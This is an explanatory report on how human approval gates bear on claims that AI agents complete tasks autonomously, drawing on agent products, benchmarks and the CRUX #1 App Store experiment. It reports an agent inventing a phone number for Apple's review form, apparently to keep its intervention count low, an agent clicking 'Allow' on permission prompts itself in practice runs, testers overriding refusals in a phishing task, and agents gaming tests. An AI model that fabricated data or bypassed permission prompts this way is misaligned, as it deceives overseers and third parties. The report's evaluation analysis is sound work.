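# Whether human approval gates void an AI agent's claim to have completed a task autonomously

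## What is an approval gate, and what does it mean to complete a task autonomously?

An approval gate is a point where an AI agent cannot proceed until someone accepts what it proposes. Developers build gates into agents because software with access to files, servers or money can do damage quickly, and a pause lets a person stop it. The pauses also make it harder to describe what the agent did. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, points out that many AI companies' safety policies treat the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously as a risk threshold. If an agent completes such a task but stops for permission on the way, it is unclear whether the agent has crossed the threshold.

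Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. This report covers agents that use those tools over many steps towards a goal. Each is built around a model, which takes in and produces text but can't run anything by itself. To run a test, the model writes a request, and the software around it, called the scaffold, runs the command and adds the output to what the model reads next. The model then writes another request, and so on until the work is done. The scaffold also holds the agent's memory and permissions, so most gates are part of it.

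Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a billing bug, test the fix and release it. Over an afternoon, the agent stops forty times for permission to take individual actions, once for approval of its plan, and once for sign-off before the release. A developer approves all forty-two requests without adding anything, and the fix works. Forty prompts is ordinary. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes developers facing dozens or hundreds of these decisions every day.

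### How a gate works

When the model proposes an action, the scaffold checks it against a policy before running it. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, the user can write rules to deny an action, ask for approval or allow it. The software checks the rules in that order and applies the first match. If no rule matches, the mode the user has chosen determines what happens. Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, but commands that only read files run without stopping.

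OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls in Codex, the rival product. The sandbox limits what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy sets when it must ask. By default, Codex edits files and runs commands inside its working folder without asking, but stops to ask before using the network or editing a file elsewhere. The same billing fix might therefore produce forty approval prompts under one policy and three under another, even with the same model.

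When the policy requires human approval, the scaffold pauses the agent and saves its state so that the work can resume later. The person then sees a short message. In Anthropic's example, the message contains a description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and a question about whether to proceed. The person can answer yes, yes without being asked again for commands of that form, yes with a switch to a mode in which software does the reviewing, or no. The developer has to look outside the message to judge whether those are the right tests to run.

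What the agent does next depends on the human's answer. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, lists four possible answers and what the model receives after each. In its example, the action awaiting approval is writing a small file of archived orders.

| Answer | What the scaffold does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Runs the action as proposed | The ordinary result: the tool wrote 14 characters to the file |
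| Edit | Runs an altered action, such as saving to a different folder | A note that a human reviewer replaced the action, what ran instead, and the result |
| Reject | Skips the action | An error message, with the person's reason if there is one |
| Respond | Skips the action and passes on the person's message | The message, in the form of a successful tool result |

The top row shows a bare approval, meaning a yes with no comment, edit, hint or added information. The model then receives the same text it would have received with no gate, with no sign that a person looked. The approval matters because it lets the action happen, but unlike an edit or a reasoned rejection, it adds no knowledge to the agent's work.

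In Claude Code, however, a person can attach a comment when approving or denying an action. Anthropic explains that after an approval, the software runs the action, then sends the comment to the model along with whatever comes next. After a denial with a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason and continues working. A denial without a comment ends the agent's turn if it happens in the main conversation. Anyone counting approvals in a log therefore needs to know whether they came with comments. It also helps to know who or what made each decision. The records that Codex can export show whether each decision was an approval or a denial, and whether it came from a user or the configuration.

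### Kinds of approval, and other kinds of help

The forty small stops in the example are permission prompts, each covering a single action.

Plan approval has a wider scope. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the source until someone approves. The user can accept the plan, ask the agent for changes, or rewrite it in a text editor. When accepting it, the user also chooses whether to review each edit by hand or let the agent run with fewer stops, which can determine how many of the forty prompts appear.

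There is some evidence that reviewing a plan can improve the work. Google added a second agent to Jules, its coding agent, to criticise and refine plans that no human was going to review. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates, though this is the company's own figure. Because the critic rewrites plans as well as reading them, the result supports the view that a reviewer who changes plans contributes something, but it is little evidence about a reviewer who only approves them.

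A phase sign-off is an approval required between two stages of a task, such as the developer's approval before the release. Even in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the user, Claude Code by default blocks releases to live systems and the merging of code changes that no human has approved. A user can also create such a gate by telling the agent to wait for a review before it deploys.

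A reserved step is one that a law, a platform rule or the rules of a test require a person to take, regardless of what the agent can do. Claude Code has something close to this in the approvals an organisation requires and the consent steps built into certain tools. Auto mode never gives these on the user's behalf, and a mode meant for unattended work blocks the actions because nobody is there to answer. A step can fall into more than one category, so the release sign-off is also a reserved step if the company's rules require an employee to authorise every billing release.

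Acceptance of the finished work comes later still. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research system in which people and agents share a web browser, and the agent shows its final answer for the user to verify. By then no part of the task is waiting for approval. A homeowner who inspects a new wall and pays for it hasn't helped to build it. But if the homeowner finds a crack and says where to add support, they have reopened the job and are helping with it. *Magentic-UI* similarly treats a follow-up request that needs action as the start of a new round of planning.

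All these approvals except acceptance are interventions, meaning human input after the task has started. Other interventions are not approvals. The developer might give a hint, such as that the bug appears only for customers who changed plan mid-month, or a correction, such as that the agent's fix rounds the wrong amount. A restart means abandoning a stuck attempt and launching the agent again, and a takeover means doing part of the work oneself, such as typing the last ten lines of the fix. Anthropic sampled 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code and had Claude sort the reasons. In 32%, the person was supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 7%, the person wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deployment. A log that records only "human input" would not separate these from bare approvals, even though they help the agent in very different ways.

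### Who asks, who answers, and what silence means

A veto looks like a gate on the screen, but the agent goes ahead unless the user stops it. Cognition's *Interactive Planning* describes how its coding agent, Devin, shows its plan and, by default, waits thirty seconds for feedback before proceeding. Clicking "Wait for my approval" turns the pause into a gate. Jules combines the two. It presents a plan with an approval button, but Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* notes that if the user navigates away, a timer eventually approves the plan.

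When the developer is away, work stops at an approval gate but continues under a veto. An agent that finishes under a veto nobody used has therefore shown that it can get past that point with no one present. An agent that finishes after forty approval gates has not shown this, even if it could have continued without them.

It also matters whether the scaffold or the model triggered the stop. Anthropic says that the Claude Code software, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Instructions can affect what the model attempts but not what the software allows. The prompts in the billing example appear at set points however confident the model is, and changing the settings removes nearly all of them. Codex also has a setting that turns off approval prompts entirely.

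A model can also decide on its own to ask. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) announced that Devin would wait for approval when it was unsure about its plan and otherwise proceed. Anthropic found that when Claude stopped on its own, it did so to get approval or confirmation 11% of the time, to present a choice between approaches 35%, to clarify a vague request 13%, and to ask for missing credentials or access 12%. Switching off permission prompts doesn't eliminate these stops. They may show that the agent lacks something it needs, but they aren't strong evidence of this. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so it may ask out of habit, or offer a choice between two approaches that would both have worked.

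An automated system can also answer approval requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends eligible requests to a reviewer agent instead of the user, leaving the main agent, its sandbox and its approval policy unchanged. Anthropic made an automated check the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026. The developer in the billing example still has a human at every gate.

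### Three claims that share one word

"Autonomously" can describe what an agent is able to do or how it is set up to work. In robotics, as Feng and colleagues report, autonomy broadly means being able to operate without a human operator for a protracted period. They use the word for the extent to which an AI agent is *designed* to operate without user involvement, so a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Their scale has five user roles, from operator to observer, with approver one step below the top. Both usages are legitimate, but an argument that switches between them can reach opposite conclusions about the billing agent. It helps to separate three claims.

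The capability claim is that the system could complete the task without human help. The run claim is that no human contributed to the result in one particular run. The deployment claim is that the system, as its users usually configure and use it, works without human involvement.

Evidence that a model can work autonomously can be poor evidence of how autonomously it works in practice. Anthropic contrasts its own usage data with tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR tests what a model can do in an idealised setting with no human interaction, while Claude Code's records show what happens in practice, when the agent pauses and people interrupt. Comparing the two in early 2026, Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

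In the billing example, if every customer's copy of the agent stops for release sign-off, the deployment claim is false, even if each customer answers within half a second. The sign-off doesn't disprove the capability claim, because the agent might well have released the fix correctly without it. Whether the run claim is true depends on whether approving a release counts as contributing to the result, which people disagree about.

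If one detail changes, a different claim becomes false. At the nineteenth permission prompt, the developer approves and comments that the rounding happens in the tax module. The model reads this, goes to the module and finds the fault. The run claim is now false for that afternoon. The capability claim still stands, since the agent might have found the module by itself ten minutes later. The deployment claim also stands if the company's customers use the same agent successfully with the prompts switched off, because they run it without the developer's comment.

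Of the three claims, the capability claim is the hardest to refute by pointing to human approvals. One approval cannot show that the agent would have failed without it, but it can leave the claim untested, and forty-two consecutive approvals create many chances for that to happen.

### The billing agent again

Many people's first reaction is that the agent plainly did not complete the task autonomously. Without the developer, it would have halted at the first gate and the bug would still be there. The most autonomous agent on Feng and colleagues' scale doesn't require user involvement and allows none beyond an emergency off-switch, and the billing agent is some way from that. The company also put the developer there for a reason, and the developer, who had the power to refuse, gave approval 42 times.

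The opposite reaction is that the developer only pressed Enter, which took no judgment. The agent found the bug, wrote the fix, ran the tests and released the result without any facts or ideas from a human. Such a developer is not unusual, since Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Feng and colleagues make the related point that an agent that can earn revenue alone and one that can do so after a simple user approval pose similar risks in practice. But an agent could be just as risky as an autonomous one without being autonomous itself.

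Neither reaction accounts for how the developer reached those answers. The log contains the same yes whether the developer read the test results before approving the release, ready to refuse if they looked wrong, or pressed Enter without opening them.

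## How do agent tests treat approvals today?

Before a run starts, anyone testing the billing agent has to decide what will happen when it asks for permission. Some testers turn off the approval gates. Others have a language model answer in the person's place. A few keep a real person and decide afterwards which of that person's inputs should count against the agent. The choice affects what a pass is evidence of, and sometimes it changes the task.

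### Removing the gate

Most tests of AI agents are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. In the usual setup, as *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the agent gets all the information at the start and then works by itself on a website, a code terminal or other software. METR's time-horizon tests also run without people. People are left out partly because of the effort involved. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that stepping in by hand is feasible for a handful of tasks but impractical for hundreds. Stepping in is also less necessary because the agent usually works in a sandbox, where a bad command harms nothing that matters.

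Evaluation software treats approval as a setting. One example is Inspect, a framework that the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs. The institute's *Inspect* guide lists over 200 ready-made evaluations. According to its *Tool Approval* page, a tester can have a person review every action by adding `--approval human` to the command that starts a test. The tester can instead use the automatic approver, a few lines of code that return the same answer whatever the agent proposes. The default answer is "approve", according to the institute's *inspect_ai.approval* reference, so a test can run with every action approved automatically.

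A tester can combine human and automatic approval. In one of the documentation's examples, a person approves shell and Python commands while the program approves everything else. In another, for an agent that operates a computer screen, a person approves only key presses and mouse clicks. Testers can also write their own approvers, such as one that accepts commands on a list and passes the rest to a person.

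Inspect's human approver can do less than a Claude Code user. The default choices are to approve, reject or terminate, and the approver cannot type in an altered action. Accepting an action therefore gives the model little more than permission, although rejecting one still tells it to try something else.

When Inspect runs an agent that has its own scaffold, such as Codex, it checks each proposed action before the agent receives it. The log leaves out automatic approvals for these agents, so a count of approvals could be too low. The count could also be too high, because rejecting one action discards every action in the same batch, and the log can still show a human approval for a command that never ran.

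Taking the person away can also make a task easier. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a simulated support desk for a phone company. Suppose a customer has no mobile data because airplane mode is on. In the standard version, a language model plays the customer and controls the phone, so the agent has to find out what is wrong and tell the customer what to press. In the "no-user" version, the agent gets a written summary of the problem and the criteria for success, and operates the phone itself.

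GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in the standard version. Removing the simulated customer raised its success rate by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25. Both models date from early 2025, so the gap may be smaller for current ones. The customer also does much more than approve, so these figures don't measure the effect of an approval gate. But they are evidence against the assumption that a test without people is always harder, since an agent that can fix a phone itself can still be bad at talking someone through the repair.

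When an agent passes with every gate off, the run claim is true because no human was there to contribute. The pass also directly supports the capability claim, at least for the tested task, but that task may be shorter than the real one.

In the billing example, the tester can copy the code into a sandbox and switch off the forty permission prompts without changing the work of finding the bug. But a sandbox has no live billing system to release to, so the tester has to end the task when the fix passes its tests or let the agent release to a dummy server. Either way, the test leaves out whatever the company's release process would have required. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar complaint about coding benchmarks, which test whether agents can write software but rarely whether they can handle accounts, credentials, platform policies and outside reviewers.

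### Simulating the approver

Some tasks need a person because only that person knows what they want. An agent can't decide for a customer whether to return a water bottle. *τ-bench* has 165 tasks of this kind, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. GPT-4 plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see. The agent has tools to read and change the company's database and must follow a policy document.

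In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchanges, the customer prefers whichever saves more money but wants to know both savings. The shop's rules allow only one. The right result is one database change, the return of the bottle, and two figures, 54.04 and 41.64, somewhere in the agent's messages.

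The policy also requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before it files the return, but the scoring doesn't check this. An agent's score is the product of two numbers, each either 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database exactly matches the correct one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. An agent that filed the return without asking would break the policy and still score 1, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that future versions could have a language model check whether the agent followed particular rules.

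The shop's software doesn't enforce the confirmation either. The function that files a return takes an order number, a list of items and a payment method, with no field for the customer's answer. The policy requires the model to ask for approval, but the model can file the return without asking, so the requirement isn't a gate.

A pass therefore shows that the agent reached the right result with a customer available to talk to. It doesn't show that the agent asked for approval, and it is weak evidence of how useful any approval was. In two failed attempts, the simulated customer's approval didn't stop the agent's mistake. In one, the customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with a mains adapter, but the agent picked the wrong one and the customer authorised the exchange without checking its features. In the other, the customer wanted to exchange a couple of items and agreed to exchange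 one, not knowing that the shop allows only one exchange per order.

Yao and colleagues argue that real customers have gaps in their knowledge too, and that the agent has to cope. That is reasonable for a test of customer service, but it makes autonomy harder to judge, because the simulated customer both approves actions and supplies preferences that the agent has to draw out in conversation. A successful run doesn't show whether the agent could have completed the task with those preferences but without approval.

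Repeating a task gives some idea of how much the result depends on the conversation, because the wording of the customer's replies varies between attempts while the script stays the same. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the 2024 experiments, passed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of passing a task on all eight of eight attempts was below 25%. A single success may therefore depend partly on what the customer happened to say, though the agent's own inconsistency could also explain the drop.

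The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each conversation in a sample, and they found customer errors in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the shop conversations. In 13% and 12% of conversations, respectively, the error was serious enough to stop the agent from completing the task, for example because the customer asked for something that contradicted the script. The phone-support test had fewer customer errors (16% of conversations, with 6% serious) because the customer could act only through a simulated phone with a limited set of controls. The annotators sorted errors by whether they blocked the task, so the figures don't measure how often a customer's mistake helped an agent pass.

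*τ²-Bench* kept the original scoring method for the airline and shop tasks. It also lets a task's designer add a check on the conversation, which could cover the customer's confirmation. Its phone-support tasks check only the final state of the system. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) still defines success in the airline and shop tasks by the database and the information conveyed. *T1-Bench* (2026), whose tasks include making, changing and cancelling bookings, also uses a simulated customer, so no real person has to be present during a run.

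### Keeping a person at the gate

In METR's early autonomy tests, the approver was a real person. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, gave 12 tasks to four agents built on versions of GPT-4 and Claude. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to phishing a real student, who had agreed to take part. A person supervised every run and often reviewed actions with side effects before the agent could take them. Supervisors approved every web-browsing action, but they sometimes let several steps of routine or low-risk work run without approving each one.

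The overseers mostly intervened to check and sometimes simulate actions that would affect the real world, to override refusals, and to correct faults in the test's tools. In the phishing task, they redirected the agent's emails to themselves and played the student. When a model wrote that it could not complete a task, they replaced the sentence with a promise to make a plan, then let it continue. The agent refused ten times in the phishing run, about 6% of its actions. Kinniment and colleagues defend these edits by saying that they wanted to test ability, not willingness, and that the replacement sentences never contained task-specific information.

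They describe the phishing run, which took more than a hundred actions, as having almost no human intervention. Yet the run included web browsing, so someone was approving those actions one by one. Evidently they didn't think a plain approval made an agent less autonomous.

This leniency about human input mattered little at the time, because the agents completed only the easiest tasks. An agent that fails even when people override its refusals and repair its tools would hardly have succeeded without that help. Leniency becomes risky when an agent succeeds, because any input the testers excused might explain the success.

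An agent succeeded in CRUX #1, an experiment Kapoor and colleagues describe that tested whether an agent could take an iPhone app all the way to Apple's App Store, including the forms, certificates and review that coding benchmarks omit. They call this kind of test an open-world evaluation, meaning a long, messy task in a real setting. Researchers study the logs closely, and people may step in at obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

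The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a scaffold suited to long tasks. The team gave it a virtual Mac with administrator rights, and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Success meant the app was published. The team also counted interventions, separating unavoidable ones from those that reflected a limitation of the agent.

Humans gave much of the permission before the run. The team spent about eight person-hours and $50 on setup, including configuring the machine so that the agent could take any action. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues report in the essay version, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, that in two practice runs, when a permission prompt on the Mac stalled a command, the agent took a screenshot and clicked "Allow" itself. A more cautious setup would have raised the count of interventions, which excludes any input given before the run.

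In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build a simple breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, complete Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple took ten days to decide. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent cut the cost of checking from $35 an hour to $3 without being told to. The app is now in the store, although its sound switch does nothing and a screenshot in its listing has formatting errors.

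The team intervened five times and excused four of those interventions. The paper's appendix lists three kinds of intervention among the four. A footnote in the essay mentions a login to the Apple developer account, which appears to be the fourth.

| What the person did | Reason | What the team attributed it to |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a two-factor login dialog | Apple's software blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs | Apple's rules |
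| Logged in to the Apple developer account | The agent had to ask a person to do this | Apple's rules |
| Approved the public release | Apple's policy requires human involvement | Required approval |
| Restarted OpenClaw | A background program had crashed | Infrastructure |
| Suggested reusing the login details | The agent could not find them | The agent |

### Does the classification hold up?

The team was right to count the missing login details against the agent, which already had them but couldn't find them and asked for help. A team member suggested using them again and completing the two-factor check. The agent searched its memory, then found a saved access key in a hidden folder and used it to resume monitoring the review without signing in. Kapoor and colleagues call this a memory-management issue rather than a gap in capability, because the agent recovered once someone prompted it.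 But on a ten-day task, remembering where things are is part of the task. The suggestion was also a hint, so the claim that the agent completed the run autonomously is false, whatever one thinks of the other four interventions.

The crash is harder to classify, and Kapoor and colleagues call it a judgement call. If the claim is about Opus 4.6, a fault in the scaffold around it reveals little about the model. If the claim is about the agent, the scaffold is part of what is being tested, so its failure counts. The second reading fits their aims better, because they also wanted to evaluate OpenClaw. They left its default settings almost unchanged so that the results would reflect what a typical user could expect, and a typical user would also have had to restart it.

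On the other hand, restarting a crashed program takes no judgment, and simple software could do it. That is a good reason to excuse the crash if we are asking whether a slightly better setup could do the task alone, but not if we are asking how the agent works for people who use the setup as it comes.

The most troubling item, which is not among the five, is that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's review form. The number was plausible but came from a range reserved for fiction. The team discovered this later in the logs. Apple approved the app despite the invented number.

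Before the run, the team told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for human input, but that it could freely hand over certain things, such as the puzzles websites use to block bots. They worried that without this explanation it might avoid asking even when it should. In the paper, they say the framing may have encouraged the agent to minimise visible requests, even if that meant inventing data. The essay says, more cautiously, that the cause is hard to establish. The agent did ask about the login details, so it was not avoiding all requests.

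The agent should have asked the team, who could supply a real number. However skilled it was, it could not have worked out which number they wanted to give Apple. Asking would have raised the count of interventions to six, possibly including a second avoidable one. Instead, the agent invented a number, which gave Apple false information but kept the count at five, a better score than it would have received for asking.

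This problem affects requests that the model chooses to make more than prompts that the scaffold imposes, because those prompts appear whether or not the agent mentions them. In *τ-bench*, an agent loses nothing by skipping the customer's confirmation, and in CRUX #1, it could expect a better assessment if it asked for less. Evaluators who count interventions therefore also need to search the logs for moments when the agent should have asked and didn't. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their log analysis is incomplete, so the phone number may not be the only case.

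They recommend that testers allow human intervention at incidental obstacles and record exactly when, why and how people step in. In one earlier experiment they survey, researchers tested whether two coding agents could train a model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when working alone and produced solutions that gamed the test, but Claude Code succeeded with human guidance. A report that mentioned the success but not the guidance would badly mislead readers about what the agent can do alone.

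CRUX #1 follows the recommendation better than most of the experiments in that survey, and the team released its logs. But a reader still has to combine the appendix with the essay's footnote to guess what all five interventions were. A dated list of the agent's requests and the person's exact replies would make that guessing unnecessary and show whether the release approval was just a yes.

### When is it right to excuse a reserved step?

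The two-factor dialog and the public release are both reserved steps, but the agent stopped at them for different reasons. It could not get past the dialog because Apple's software blocks simulated clicks there. It stopped before the release because the team, to comply with Apple's policy, had told it to ask first.

Excusing such steps makes sense for the capability claim, provided that the claim leaves them out. CRUX #1 supports the claim that an agent can do nearly all the work that Apple allows software to do in publishing a simple app, but not the claim that an agent can publish one with no human at all. Kapoor and colleagues say that the agent came close to fully automating the process but did not do so. They report a single run, and note that one success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed.

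The distinction matters for spam. The CRUX #1 researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing because people might soon use agents to submit apps in large numbers. The eight hours of setup wouldn't deter a spammer, who would do it only once. If the steps Apple reserves for humans recur with every app, a person would have to step in each time, though perhaps for only a few seconds. CRUX #1 published only one app, so it can't show how often those steps would recur. A spammer could also tell the agent not to ask before releasing an app, so the blocked dialog is probably the stronger safeguard.

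Apple's rule doesn't excuse human involvement when judging the run claim, because that claim depends on what the person did at the step, not why they were involved. A reviewer who catches a serious bug has helped just as much whether the law required the review or she volunteered.

On that test, the two reserved steps in CRUX #1 look fairly harmless. Approving a login dialog adds nothing to the app. The release approval gave the team a chance to correct the app, but it went out with its broken sound switch and faulty screenshot, so they evidently fixed neither. Someone who thinks permission itself is a contribution would still count both steps. The case for ignoring them depends on how little people changed in this run, so testers would have to make that case again for each new run.

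Excusing steps reserved for humans is hardest to defend for the deployment claim. Anyone who publishes through the App Store has to follow Apple's rules, so their agents will stop where this one did. A company that cited CRUX #1 to advertise fully automatic publishing would be misleading its customers.

The answer can change when the rule is less widespread. In the billing example, one company might require an employee to authorise every release while most other customers don't. That company's sign-off doesn't show how the agent usually works, and neither do approvals required only for a test. In 2023, METR's overseers approved every browsing action as a safety precaution for their own experiments, which isn't evidence that ordinary users of the same agents would have had to approve anything.

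## Does a gate describe the agent or only the way it is deployed?

METR's overseers could have stopped approving web pages in 2023 without changing the agents at all. The models would have been the same, and so would their tools. The billing agent's forty permission prompts are similar, because the developer can turn nearly all of them off in the settings. This suggests an argument for ignoring gates when judging what an agent can do, which we can call the configuration argument:

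1. An approval gate is a setting of the scaffold.
2. Switching it off leaves the model and its tools unchanged.
3. The capability claim is about what the system could do, not how someone has set it up.
4. So the presence of a gate doesn't refute the capability claim.

The first premise is easy to check in AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* that each AutoGen agent has a parameter called `human_input_mode`. When it is set to "always", the agent asks a person for input after every step. With "terminate", the agent continues until someone tells it to stop, and with "never", it doesn't wait for anyone. A developer can remove the request for human input by changing one word, whichever model the agent uses.

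The second premise works well for permission prompts but less well for plan approval. When a developer turns off Claude Code's plan mode, the agent no longer has to wait for approval, but it also no longer has to explore the code and write a plan before editing. Writing the plan might have helped even if nobody read it. A tester who wants to remove only the human reviewer should keep the planning stage and have a program accept the plan.

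The third premise depends on what counts as the system. Counting every scaffold setting as part of it seems too strict, since users change these settings from one task to the next. The billing agent would become a different system when its prompts were off, and we couldn't be certain that a test of one applied to the other. It makes more sense to fix the model, the tools and the instructions, and let the permission settings vary. Some faults in the scaffold still count against the agent as a whole, such as the OpenClaw crash in CRUX #1, which no user could have prevented by changing a setting.

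Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, compare agents to employees, who may be fully able to do a task and still need approval first. Working at ExxonMobil, they rate each agent twice on five-level scales, once for what it can do and once for what the company allows it to do. So a gate isn't evidence that an agent is unable to do a task, though that doesn't show the agent could do it alone.

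One of the company's agents finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues rate its capability at level 4, meaning that it can plan and complete open-ended work from a goal. They run it at level 3, where a supervisor approves consequential actions, because a bad repair could corrupt data that depends on it. The company could restrict the same agent to giving advice, then later let it act, without reassessing its capability.

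This shows how an agent's capability and its permission to act can differ in a real business, but it doesn't test whether the agent could work unsupervised. Zheng and colleagues base the capability rating on how the system breaks a goal into steps and combines its tools, not on how often its repairs succeed without supervision.

### Autonomy as a design decision

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, develops the same idea, arguing that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is without changing its capabilities or surroundings. It also separates autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

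To show that autonomy can vary while the agent and its task stay the same, they imagine one agent with a fixed model, tools and computer. The user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Only the user's role changes. The table gives their five roles, each with an equivalent arrangement for the billing agent.

| Level and user's role | The research request | The billing agent |
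|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans the work. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request | The developer decides each step and calls on the agent for pieces of it |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work. The user edits the plan, analyses the data and can take over at any point | The developer rewrites the plan and fixes part of the code |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks for the user's expertise and preferences | The developer comments on the plan and the agent revises it |
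| 4. Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on something consequential | The agent stops only for the release |
| 5. Observer | The agent writes the whole report. The user can read the logs or shut everything down | The agent releases the fix itself, and the developer can't send it messages |

The billing agent as first described, with its forty-two bare approvals, doesn't fit neatly into any row. Feng and colleagues list approval before actions among the controls an agent needs at level 1, so the forty-two stops would put the billing agent at the bottom. But the agent did all the planning, and the developer contributed no preferences or expertise at those stops, which is more like level 4.

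Changing the settings makes the classification easier. If the developer turns off the permission prompts and plan approval but keeps the release sign-off, the agent is clearly at level 4. If the developer removes the sign-off too, the agent is close to level 5, but doesn't reach it while the developer can still interrupt and type a correction. The agent's skill at finding billing bugs is the same throughout. The lower rows depend on more than settings, since a developer becomes a collaborator by doing some of the work.

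Commercial products vary in the same way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) used public documents to place 30 widely used agents on this scale, and found that most operate across a range of levels. It put ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4. It put HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build their own agents, at levels 1 to 3 while someone is designing an agent and at level 5 once events trigger that agent automatically. The designer chooses whether actions need approval. By default they do, though automatically triggered agents can run in the background without it. Breeze's level of autonomy therefore depends on how it is configured.

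The framework supports the configuration argument but limits how it can be used. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how developers design an agent to work, so under their definition adding a gate makes the agent less autonomous. Someone who cites them to show that the gated billing agent is "fully autonomous" has misread them. Their framework does support the claim that the agent may be just as *capable* as one with no gates.

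*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers define and measure agents, notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. If the developer can choose the level of autonomy separately from the agent's capability, evaluators can't infer that level from a high benchmark score. Feng and colleagues therefore want evaluators to also measure how much involvement an agent needs from its user.

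### Levels of AGI

In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) make a similar separation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They grade systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, from level 0, where a person does everything without AI, to level 5, where the AI is fully autonomous. These autonomy levels describe the AI's role, while Feng and colleagues' levels describe the user's, which can cause confusion when both use the same term. The "consultant" at Morris and colleagues' level 2 is an AI that helps when someone calls on it, while the "consultant" at Feng and colleagues' level 3 is the human.

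Morris and colleagues say that a definition of AGI should focus on potential, not deployment. A system that can do the required tasks qualifies even if nobody has released it. They don't want a definition to depend on legal, social and ethical obstacles unrelated to the technology. They add that people might build an AGI and choose not to deploy it autonomously, just as a learner might take a driving test in an ordinary car even when self-driving cars are widely available.

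They tie autonomy to capability more closely than Feng and colleagues do. They say greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level people will use. They expect a fully autonomous personal assistant to require an AGI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults. Feng and colleagues think a much weaker agent can work autonomously if its task is simple and well defined. The billing example fits their view better, since fixing one company's bug doesn't require general intelligence. But neither paper gives any reason to infer low capability from low autonomy, which is the inference the configuration argument rejects.

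Under Morris and colleagues' principle, demonstrating the ability is enough, but someone still has to demonstrate it. A developer who says "it could do this without the prompts" has answered the complaint that the prompts are on, but hasn't yet shown that the agent can do the task without them.

A deployed system can also perform below its capability without anyone choosing to limit it. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as better than most people at drawing, but they think its results in practice may have been worse because most users found it hard to write good prompts. A poor result from a deployed agent may similarly reflect the interface or the user. The configuration argument does not cover these cases because it applies only to limits that someone can switch off.

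### Reading the gate in the code

If a gate is a setting, an evaluator may be able to find it without running the agent. Cihon and colleagues tried this with applications built on AutoGen. They scored five attributes, two about the agent's possible impact and three about oversight.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Particular tools set up in advance | Can run any code |
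| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Flexible, but with a limit on the number of exchanges | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

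Three researchers gave ten applications a human-in-the-loop score based on the value of `human_input_mode`. "Always" meant lower autonomy, "terminate" or a mixture meant the middle level, and "never" meant higher autonomy. In the final results they agreed on, seven applications got the highest autonomy score, one got the middle score and two got the lowest. Their separate ratings agreed fairly well, at 0.65 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on actions was much weaker, at 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools, which are harder to find and assess.

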